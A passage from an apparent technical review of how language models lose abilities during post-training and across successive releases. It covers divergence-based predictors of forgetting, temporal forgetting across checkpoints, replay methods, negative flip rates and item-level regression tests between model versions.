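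Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that this divergence predicts forgetting whatever the training method. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use under many settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and they attribute the rest to noisy measurement. In a more controlled test, they took a small image classifier that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, and trained it further on digits only. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. They also worked out which correct labels would cause the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests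 that divergence matters more than the training method.

Chen and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning forgets less, mainly because it trains on the model's own current answers, but they disagree about how closely divergence tracks forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52, accounting for 27% of the variation. This percentage is not strictly comparable with Shenfeld and colleagues' figure, because they fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line across very different tasks. Individual cases are more informative. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU using correct answers it had written before training, divergence was 39.3 and scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. When they used a larger model's answers instead, divergence rose to 48.4, but scores fell by only 28.9 points. In both models for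 which they list divergences, reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting on every task, so much of the overall correlation may come from the difference between reinforcement learning and the other methods.

In a third test, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each correlation is based on only six training methods.

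Divergence looks useful for comparing runs on the same task, especially runs with different training methods. It is too unreliable to replace tests of old abilities, and it would not show which ability had declined. Results on preference training also conflict, and the reason is unclear. SimPO and DPO both learn from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, while in CapTrack DPO caused little. This may be because DPO compares the model with a frozen original and SimPO does not. But when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, forgetting hardly changed in most cases.

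### What this leaves open about commercial models

These experiments depend on knowing the starting model. When a company replaces one commercial model with another, outsiders usually don't know whether the new one was trained further from the old one's weights or pretrained from scratch. If it was pretrained from scratch, nothing was overwritten, and the new model may never have had the missing ability. The user still loses that ability, but replaying old data or choosing a gentler training method would be the wrong remedy.

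Even when a new model continues from the old one, outsiders don't know the training data or the order of the training stages, so they can't attribute a loss to a particular stage. Open models have a milder form of this problem, and Thede and colleagues warn that undisclosed earlier training may account for some of the differences between the model families they studied. They also measure changes relative to each model's starting score, which adds to the uncertainty because a five-point fall counts as −10% for a model that started at 50% and about −6% for one that started at 80%.

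The rates of loss in these experiments don't carry over to commercial models either. Thede and colleagues deliberately used the same recipe for every model instead of tuning it for each, so commercial models may lose abilities less often than these figures suggest, at least the abilities their developers test. On the other hand, commercial models may go through far more post-training than the models in these experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is still unknown how divergence relates to forgetting in the largest models.

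## Saved checkpoints: abilities that appear and vanish during training

Comparing a model only before and after training misses any ability it gained and then lost in between. If the model fails a question before training, solves it at a checkpoint saved halfway through, and fails it again at the end, the comparison shows no change. Giving the same test to a series of checkpoints reveals the temporary success, roughly when the model lost the ability, and whether the ability stayed lost or kept returning.

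In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers. They saved eight checkpoints in each of the six training runs. Before training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved only 0.6% of OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, so a before-and-after comparison could have found at most 0.6% of the questions lost. After reinforcement learning, it solved 18.8%. But 36.1% of the questions were solved by at least one of the eight checkpoints, so the model had solved 17.3% of the questions at some point during training but failed them at the end.

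Li and colleagues call this temporal forgetting, and measure it as the share of questions that some checkpoint answered correctly and the last one answered wrongly. Across their three largest benchmarks it ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%:

| Model and training | Benchmark | Last checkpoint correct | Any checkpoint correct | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 79.8% | 86.2% | 6.4% |
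| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | MATH-500 | 36.2% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning | GPQA Diamond | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1% |

The paper's abstract describes the range as a share of "final errors", but its results table gives shares of all questions. The results on these benchmarks range from 17% to 75% when calculated as shares of the last checkpoint's errors.

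### How much of the forgetting is luck

The highest figures all come from GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have four options each. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses afresh at each of eight checkpoints. The chance that it is right at least once in the first seven and wrong at the last is

(1 − 0.75⁷) × 0.75 = 65%.

The model with 56.1% forgetting finished with a score of 25.3%, about what it would get by guessing, so the 56.1% figure is very weak evidence that it forgot anything. Harmon and colleagues subtracted an estimate of lucky answers from their counts, but Li and colleagues did not.

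Questions without options have a milder form of the same problem. Take a question that a model solves 10% of the time, and suppose that training never changes this. If a tester tries it once at each of eight checkpoints, it counts as forgotten with probability

(1 − 0.9⁷) × 0.9 = 47%.

Forgetting scores are biased because they compare the last checkpoint's result with the best of many. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints, from 9% with two to 24% with four and 78% with twenty, so scores from series of different lengths are not comparable.

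Li and colleagues guarded against this by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so the same checkpoint gives the same answer every time. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks, and one different token early in a long solution can change the final answer. Some answers can therefore change by chance from one checkpoint to the next, even if the model's underlying skill has stayed the same.

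Their second experiment gives better evidence. They sampled 64 answers to each question from every checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model and found that pass rates on individual competition problems varied during training.

### Sampling from several checkpoints

The 64 answers also allowed Li and colleagues to test a way of getting lost solutions back. Someone who wants many attempts at a problem normally draws them all from the finished model. In temporal sampling, the first attempt comes from the last checkpoint, the second from the one before it, and so on in rotation. If checkpoint j has pass probability r_j and contributes k_j attempts, the chance of at least one success is

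1 − Π (1 − r_j)^(k_j).

Suppose the finished model never solves a problem, but two of the eight checkpoints each solve it 10% of the time. Sixty-four attempts with the finished model would all fail. Dividing the 64 attempts equally among the eight checkpoints gives those two a total of 16 attempts, with an 81% chance that at least one succeeds.

Rotation gains nothing if the pass probability is the same at every checkpoint. An improvement larger than sampling noise therefore shows that the checkpoints really differ, which a count of forgotten questions can't establish by itself. With 64 attempts per problem, using all eight checkpoints instead of the last one raised scores by at least this many points:

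| How success is counted | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 64 answers is correct | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| The most common answer is correct | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The answer a scoring model prefers is correct | 7 | 8 | 1 |

On AIME 2024, five attempts spread over the checkpoints did as well as 64 attempts from the last checkpoint. But a yearly AIME set has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems. All these gains also come from a single training run. The result in the first row is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer among 64. A user who asks once gets no benefit, because the first attempt comes from the last checkpoint.

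Sampling from several checkpoints requires storing and running all of them, as preserving released models does on a larger scale. Li and colleagues reduced the storage needed by training and saving only a small set of added weights. Sampling from eight of these checkpoints still gave better results than sampling from only the last one.

### Splitting improvement into gain and loss

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, follow pass probabilities instead of single right or wrong answers. For each question, let m_start and m_end be the pass probabilities at the first and last checkpoints, and let m* be the highest value at any checkpoint, including the first. They define two averages over all questions:

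attained gain = average of (m* − m_start)

unrecovered loss = average of (m* − m_end)

Subtracting the unrecovered loss from the attained gain cancels m*, leaving the average of m_end − m_start, which is the ordinary improvement in the score. A question that goes from 20% to 70% and back to 40% has an attained gain of 50 points, an unrecovered loss of 30 and a net gain of 20. A question that falls from 60% to 40% has no attained gain and an unrecovered loss of 20, so the loss measure also covers abilities the model had before training began.

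For one of their runs, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning. Its average pass probability on test questions rose from 23.7% to 34.4%. The attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss 17.5:

28.2 − 17.5 = 10.7 = 34.4 − 23.7.

If the model had kept its best pass probability on every question, its final score would have been 51.9%. Different questions peaked at different times, so possibly no single checkpoint scored close to that.

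Taking the best of several checkpoints creates a bias here too, even with many answers per question. With 160 answers, the estimate for a question whose true pass probability is a constant 10% has a standard error of 2.4 points. The highest of eight such estimates will average about 13.4%, which would look like a loss of 3.4 points in a model that had not changed. Shen and colleagues avoid this by splitting the 160 answers at random into two halves, using one to choose the best checkpoint and the other to measure its pass probability. They then swap the halves, average the two results, and repeat this with 100 different splits. The chosen checkpoint is sometimes not the true best, so the method tends to understate forgetting, but on average it doesn't show forgetting where there is none.

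The same bias affects some of the evidence in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on problems that combine images and text. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. Some of that rise would occur even if the model weren't changing, because with each further test, more problems will have been solved at least once. The researchers also retested the model on training problems it had "mastered", meaning that all its sampled answers had been correct, and found at least one wrong answer in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%). A model with a constant 97% chance of getting each answer right would give at least one wrong answer in 22% of reviews, assuming eight answers per problem, the paper's usual number.

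Their controlled experiment is more convincing. Starting from one checkpoint, they let the model practise the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay, then checked how many it still answered correctly on all 16 attempts. The delayed group had fallen behind by the time its practice began, and the gap grew as the delay rose from 5 steps to 40. Luck affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference.

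### Why a fixed set of problems still gives shifting training data

These losses are more surprising than forgetting after a switch from one task to another, because the developer draws problems evenly from the same set throughout training. Reinforcement learning does relatively little damage to unrelated tasks, as reported in the previous section, but these losses occur on the task the model is practising.

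Both studies use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. In the version that Shen and colleagues use, the training signal for an answer is its score minus the group's average. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. For a problem with pass probability p, the chance that a group of eight has any effect is

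1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 95%, and 8% when p is 99% or 1%. So as the model improves, the problems it has mastered drop out of training, and nothing then stops training on other problems from damaging its ability to solve them. If its success rate on a mastered problem slips to 90%, it will soon produce wrong answers and the problem will return to training. If the rate falls close to zero, the problem probably won't return, because the model would first have to produce a correct answer by chance.

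The model's answers also change during training. When the model starts solving a problem in a new way, later training reinforces that way, and the model no longer practices the old one. Shen and colleagues call this kind of loss endogenous forgetting because the training process itself causes the shift.

To test whether the order of these examples itself matters, they saved the correct answers that had contributed to a reinforcement learning run. They then trained two fresh copies of the original model on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, one in the original order and the other in random order. The answers and settings were identical, so any difference between the copies must come from the order.

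The comparison covered six combinations of model and task, and the ordered copy had the larger unrecovered loss in all of them. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order, with final scores of 53.2% and 57.0%. But the original order also produced a larger attained gain in all six cases, and the ordered copy had the higher final score in two. Training in an order that follows the model's own progress seems to help it learn more, though it also loses more of what it learned.

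The shuffled copies still lost between 2.8 and 7.2 points, so order is not the only cause. Shen and colleagues also repeated the experiment and kept the answers from groups that were entirely correct. The ordered copies still forgot more than the shuffled ones, so mastered problems dropping out cannot explain the whole effect.

Order can matter in pretraining too. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) trained models first on program code or artificial patterns, then on ordinary text. The models began to lose what they had learned from the code or patterns as soon as the ordinary text began. Spreading the same amount of code or patterns over the whole run, as 5% of every batch, prevented the loss.

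### Replaying old successes

Shuffling is impossible in a real run because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead kept a store of correct answers from earlier in the run and mixed some of them into each training step. They favoured problems that the model currently solved least often, and avoided repeating the same ones too soon. These are five of their eight comparisons:

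| Model and task | Final score, standard → with replay | Unrecovered loss, standard → with replay | Solved within 64 attempts: original model | Standard | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 34.4% → 41.3% | 17.5 → 4.5 | 77.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 19.7% → 19.9% | 7.7 → 1.7 | 60.2% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 60.5% → 59.6% | 9.1 → 6.6 | 80.8% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
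| Qwen2.5 3B, logic puzzles | 93.4% → 96.6% | 5.7 → 2.4 | 76.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, letter arithmetic | 31.8% → 58.6% | 0.2 → 1.7 | 22.4% | 31.8% | 59.4% |

Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of the eight comparisons. Its effect on first-attempt scores was less consistent, but it always increased the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. In mathematics and programming, standard training had cut that share well below the original model's, which is the loss of variety described in the previous section. Replay recovered most of the difference but never all of it. It also slowed learning in some cases. The Qwen3 model's attained gain, for example, fell from 28.2 to 22.1 points.

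Forgetting can halt training, as it did on letter-arithmetic puzzles, in which each letter stands for a digit. At first the model solved under 1% of the puzzles in a single attempt, but 22.4% within 64 attempts. Under standard training, it largely stopped improving within 150 steps. By the end it solved the same share of puzzles in 64 attempts as in one, so it either almost always solved a given puzzle or never did. This left no groups of attempts with mixed results for it to learn from. The unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points, partly because the model had learned little that it could lose. A solution that turns up once in a hundred attempts also barely affects an average pass probability, even if it is the model's only starting point for learning that puzzle.

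On mathematics, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked less well than replay. The penalty held back learning and still left more unrecovered loss. Shen and colleagues point out that such a penalty can protect only abilities the original model already had, not those learned since.

Qin and colleagues had the model solve problems it had already mastered again, instead of reusing stored answers. These reviews made up about 2% of training but raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%. They can restore the model's ability to solve a problem only while it still succeeds sometimes, whereas stored answers can also help after it has stopped succeeding at all.

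These training runs used models with at most 8 billion weights, and nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check. Shen and colleagues expect the same mechanism in larger models, though perhaps with less damage because larger models have more capacity to keep skills separate. It is harder to measure how likely a model is to write a good story or a tactful reply, so these studies provide little evidence about losses in those abilities.

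### Public checkpoint series

Most developers publish only finished models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes checkpoints from the middle of pretraining as relatively rare, and relies mainly on OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI with an unusually complete series. It also uses Hugging Face's SmolLM2, but the checkpoints for the smaller SmolLM2 models start fairly late in training, so they miss any abilities that appear and vanish before then. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is an older, widely used series that covers models of many sizes.

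Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, used Pythia and an earlier OLMo model to follow one simple rule of English. After "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she", although "he" is more common overall. They first trained a tiny model, with 11.5 million weights, on web text. By step 925 it chose the right pronoun in 94% of test cases, but by step 3,500 it almost never did. It still completed "Tom cried because" correctly, so it could still handle such sentences, but its general preference for "he" had become strong enough to override the name.

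The training data had not changed, and the loss curve did not show the collapse, though developers usually use it to track progress. Like an aggregate benchmark score, the loss is an average. It is taken over every token in the text, and pronouns after girls' names are a very small share of those tokens.

All the public models learned the rule early in training too. The smaller Pythia models then lost it, and performance generally fell further in smaller models. Models with 410 million weights or more did not collapse. Two of the four predictions Li and Sreedhar had registered in advance for these models failed, one very narrowly, but the predicted ordering by size held.

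Whether the rule survives seems to depend on how often the training text supports it. In a collection of simple children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name, the rule lasted to the end of all nine runs. Li and Sreedhar then changed every such "she" to "he", which destroyed the rule in all three runs. Adding supporting examples to the web text did not restore the rule, even at three times the density found in the stories. They tried these edits only on their 11.5-million-weight model, so it is unknown whether lost rules would be as hard to restore in a larger one.

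Scores from the middle of a training run can understate what a model has learned. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models trained from start to finish on just 20 or 40 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse, probably because they had not yet gone through the period of smaller weight changes that ends a complete run. Failing a test mid-run is therefore weak evidence that the model had not learned the ability by then. It is much better evidence of a real loss if the model passes at several checkpoints and then stops passing.

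## Successive releases compared item by item

Anyone with access to two releases can test both on the same items, even without checkpoints or training records. Comparing the results shows what a user would lose by upgrading, though not how the loss arose.

### The negative flip rate

The term "negative flip" comes from image classification. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some photos that the old version got right. The paper calls the share of all test images that flip this way the negative flip rate.

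Negative flips can occur without any change in data or design. Yan and colleagues compared two image networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of the images.

Some later studies divide by a different total, so their rates look much higher:

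rate over all items = (old right, new wrong) / (all items)

rate over the old model's correct items = (old right, new wrong) / (old right)

Losses can be measured as a share of all items or as a share of the items the old model got right. The second rate equals the first divided by the old model's accuracy. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reports an update of Microsoft's small Phi models in which 2.0% of items on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from right to wrong. But the old model had solved only 3.4% of the items, so the new one failed 59% of those. The first rate is useful to someone who cares about the benchmark as a whole, and the second to someone who relied on the old model's successes.

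The first rate also can't exceed the new model's error rate, which makes accurate models look more compatible with their predecessors. To correct for this, Yan and colleagues divide it by the rate expected if the two models made their mistakes independently:

relative rate = (negative flip rate) / (old accuracy × new error rate)

Two small networks each had an error rate of about 30%. If their errors had been independent, the flip rate would have been 21%. The measured rate was 6.4%, about 30% of that, because the networks mostly failed on the same images.

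Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent flips. Companies often adapt a base model to one task by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and they have to train a new adapter when the base model changes. The *MUSCLE* method trains the new adapter further on the task's examples. For each token the model predicts correctly, it learns to match the probabilities of the new model as ordinarily trained, and for the other tokens it learns to match those of the old model.

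The best result came from the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The compatibility adapter cut the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% of all items, but it also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, which would have reduced flips anyway. The relative rate fell from 52% to 41%, so about half of the improvement came from closer agreement with the old model. The method helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate, and in one update with a large accuracy gap it lowered the mathematics score by three points. It requires both models' weights and training data for the task, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it.

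### Telling real changes from luck

These studies tested each model once per item. If both models have a 50% pass probability on an item, the old one will be right and the new one wrong in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of comparisons, although the pass probability is the same. A real loss can also go undetected. If the pass probability falls from 90% to 40%, a negative flip appears in only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of comparisons.

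Cacioli dealt with this by sampling ten answers to every item from each model. The 2,000 items came from MMLU-Pro, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B.

To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it helps to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's imprecision. For each model, the standard error of a pass rate is

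SEM = s √(1 − r),

where s is the standard deviation of pass rates across items and r is the reliability of those pass rates. Cacioli estimated r by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two random halves and measuring how well the halves agreed. The index for an item is then

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²),

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For the Llama pair the standard errors were 0.058 and 0.062, which combine to 0.085, so a pass rate had to move by more than 1.96 × 0.085, or 16.7 percentage points. Pass rates from ten answers move in steps of ten points, so a difference of two answers was enough.

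| Update | Change in score | Reliably improved | Reliably deteriorated | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | 28.0% |

The losses differed by subject. Llama 3.1 gained in law, psychology and economics, but in physics only 66 items improved for every 100 that deteriorated. Qwen3 gained in physics, psychology and economics, but in law 80 items improved for every 100 that deteriorated.

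Some of these changes must be noise, because an item counts as reliably changed if its score shifts by just two answers in ten. If an item's pass probability stays at 50%, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses one standard error for all items, which is small largely because so many items are always right or always wrong. Still, the size of the changes suggests that many are real. Among items classed as reliably changed, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. An item that stayed at 50% would shift by five or more only about 4% of the time.

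Cacioli also compared the counts with a permutation null, the counts that appear when version labels are assigned at random. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the null's 95th percentile of 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. The labels seem to have been swapped on each item's whole block of ten answers, since that would produce almost exactly the published thresholds. Such a swap turns a fall from nine correct answers to one into a rise from one to nine, so it randomises the direction of a change but keeps its size. With 560 changed items, improvements and deteriorations could not both exceed 299. If so, the test shows only that losses did not outnumber gains, which was already clear from the higher score, and it is weak evidence either way about whether Qwen3's individual losses were real.

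Llama did have more deteriorations than under the null, 270 compared with 229, but the paper's Llama counts conflict. A churn of 21.3% is 426 items, while the improvements and deteriorations in this comparison total 591. Llama's churn figure is therefore less reliable than Qwen's 28%, for which the counts agree.

Regression toward the mean also complicates the comparison. Of the 187 analysable items that Llama 3 had passed at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Of the 454 that it had passed at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Items near the top of the range had little room to rise, and some were there partly by luck. Cacioli replies that this effect would not single out physics in one model family and law in the other. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a subject in which the old model scored high has further to fall, and the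 two families may have started high in different subjects.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared these results with those from the usual method, which takes one greedy answer per item. The usual method missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed (42%), and 83 of the 329 items it flagged (25%) had not reliably changed.

### Three GPT releases, fifty attempts per item

Xu and Wu applied repeated sampling to much stronger commercial models, with five times as many attempts. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions in many disciplines from SuperGPQA, 100 hard olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench. Each model attempted every item 50 times, for a total of 135,000 answers. The prompts and settings stayed the same, as they would if a customer changed only the model name in existing software.

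Xu and Wu counted an item as a reliable regression if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good at the item. For a fall from 40 correct answers out of 50 to 25, that probability is about 0.3%. Testing hundreds of items at the usual 5% level would produce many false alarms, so they adjusted the cut-off to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to at most 5%.

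For most items, the significance test was the harder condition to meet. A fall from 40 correct answers out of 50 to 30 is exactly 20 points, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time, too often to remain significant after the adjustment. Lowering the 20-point threshold to 10 therefore changed little. For the same reason, Xu and Wu will have missed many real but moderate losses.

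Their permutation null was more informative than Cacioli's. For each item they pooled all 100 answers from the two models, dealt them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the whole classification. Mixing individual answers removes any real difference between the models, so whatever remains is noise. In all nine comparisons, at least 95% of the 1,000 shuffles flagged no items at all. The real data gave these results:

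| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
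| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The clearest example is the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on Omni-MATH. The average pass rate rose from 45.7% to 53.0%, so one attempt at each of the 100 problems would produce 7.3 more correct answers on average. Seventeen problems became reliably easier for the model, six became reliably harder, 59 were practically unchanged, and 18 were inconclusive. The pass rate on each of the six harder problems fell by at least 20 percentage points, a combined loss of at least 1.2 expected correct answers, so gains on other problems must have totaled at least 8.5.

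The next upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, undid part of the gain on Omni-MATH, with fifteen problems regressing and nine improving. Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, however, only five problems regressed and ten improved, because some results changed in the first upgrade and reversed in the second. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would therefore have seen much less change on these problems than one who took both upgrades. Saved checkpoints from a single training run show the same pattern.

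On SuperGPQA, 24 of the 500 items reliably regressed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, but breaking the score down by subject would not have revealed these losses. The average rose in all ten subjects with at least ten items, although by only 0.1 points in science. Gains and losses can cancel within a subject, as they do across a whole benchmark. A subject breakdown does sometimes catch a loss, as Cacioli's results for physics and law show.

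To simulate an ordinary evaluation, Xu and Wu also drew one answer per item at random from their archive. The nine comparisons contained 202 reliable regressions, counting an item once for each comparison in which it regressed. The single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of these cases. They also went from right to wrong in 88 other cases, including eight in which the new model had reliably improved. An engineer who investigated every change from right to wrong would have spent about half the effort on items without a reliable regression and missed more than half of the reliable regressions.

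The regression rates in these results depend on how Xu and Wu chose the benchmarks. Of the eleven candidates they screened, they took the one with the most headroom in each of three categories, and required at least 35% of the sampled items to have headroom. In the samples, 43% of SuperGPQA items, 57% of IFBench prompts and 70% of Omni-MATH problems did. The regression rates therefore apply to benchmarks on which these models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. On SuperGPQA, regressions amounted to about a tenth of the items with headroom. If the ratio were the same on MMLU-Pro, where only 7% of items had headroom, fewer than 1% of all items would show a regression, even if the models had lost just as much.

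Counts of individual answers confirm that Sol's decline on IFBench was almost entirely in formatting. Of GPT-5.5's 15,000 answers, 771 passed the loose rule but failed the strict one, compared with 1,352 for Sol. The number that failed both rules only rose from 4,528 to 4,534. In the previous upgrade, better formatting accounted for 1.2 points of the 1.9-point gain. Xu and Wu classified individual prompts only under the strict rule, so it is unclear how many of the 40 prompts that regressed between GPT-5.5 and Sol would also count as regressions under the loose one. The totals could be nearly equal because some prompts improved while others got worse.

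Another weakness is that Xu and Wu queried the models one after another, first GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5, then Sol, over two weeks in July and August 2026. If OpenAI changed something on its servers during that time, the change would look like a difference between models, and the permutation null could not reveal it. Alternating between the models would have avoided this problem. There is no sign of such a change, and only a large one could explain shifts of 20 points or more, in both directions, on so many items. The study also covers only one vendor.

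### Other tasks and other vendors

The same upgrade also brought losses in office work. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared the models as agents in 711 workflows. Toloka, which sells AI evaluation, published it in July 2026. The agent had to read records, apply a policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Each model tried every task five times. Sol scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and 4.0 points below it at a higher setting. The upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had raised the score on the same tasks by 3.0 points. Sol did beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests, although those compared Sol at its maximum effort with GPT-5.5 at a lower setting.

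At medium effort, the loss was 1.3 points on the easiest fifth of the tasks, 7.9 points on tasks of moderate difficulty, where the models had the most headroom, and close to zero on the hardest fifth. Toloka also read the workflows that had gone from reliable success to reliable failure. In two-thirds of them, the agent had taken an extra action, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or had written a wrong value. It had almost always found the right information. Many of these losses therefore look like changes in behaviour that better instructions might fix. The timing problem is worse here than in Xu and Wu's study because Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July. Toloka acknowledges that hidden changes to the service could have contributed.

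*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama on a task from search-engine research. The model grades how well a passage answers a query, from 0 to 3, and the grade counts as correct if it matches a human assessor's. The paper uses two prompts. UMBRELA has the model give the grade directly, while EXAM has it rate how well the passage answers a list of questions and then derives the grade from those ratings.

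Under UMBRELA, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7% of its grades went from right to wrong. That rate was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which belong to a rapid series of small updates, and 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini.

The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades. The older model, GPT-4o Mini, was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on the dataset. Losing 28% of those correct grades would lower agreement by at most 17 points, but agreement fell by 20 to 22. The newer model therefore got wrong about half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

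With the EXAM prompt, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised agreement with the human grades, and only 11.5% of grades went from right to wrong. This suggests that the UMBRELA prompt suited GPT-5 Mini badly, not that the newer model was simply worse at judging relevance. But neither prompt brought GPT-5 Mini up to the level GPT-4o Mini had reached with UMBRELA, and it is unclear from these results whether a third prompt would.

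The smaller rates need more caution, because Yu and colleagues took one answer per item at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. When they repeated the test three times for the Gemini Flash models on one dataset, overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual grades can change back and forth while the average stays stable, so part of the 2.3% may be noise. A loss of half the correct grades is far too large to be noise.

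To look for causes, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' written reasoning in cases that a newer Gemini Flash version had graded incorrectly. Under UMBRELA, it attributed 31% of the failures to giving one detail too much weight. Under EXAM, it labeled 18% as sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it. A human check of 50 cases supported these labels. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study and had been given the correct grades, so the results are best read as a list of likely causes.

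### Predicting which items will flip

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether the models' own probabilities and internal activity can identify the requests a new model is likely to get wrong. A customer who could identify those requests could send only them to a person or to the old model. The main experiments covered five updates of open-weight Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

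The first comparison covered only items that the old model had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the new models failed 25% to 29% of these. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the failure rate ranged from 5% for one Qwen update to 55% for the Mistral update, even though Mistral's overall score had risen by 1.8 points.

The simplest warning signal is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Another is likelihood drift, which compares how probable the two models find the new model's answer y:

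drift = [log p_new(y) − log p_old(y)] / (number of tokens in y).

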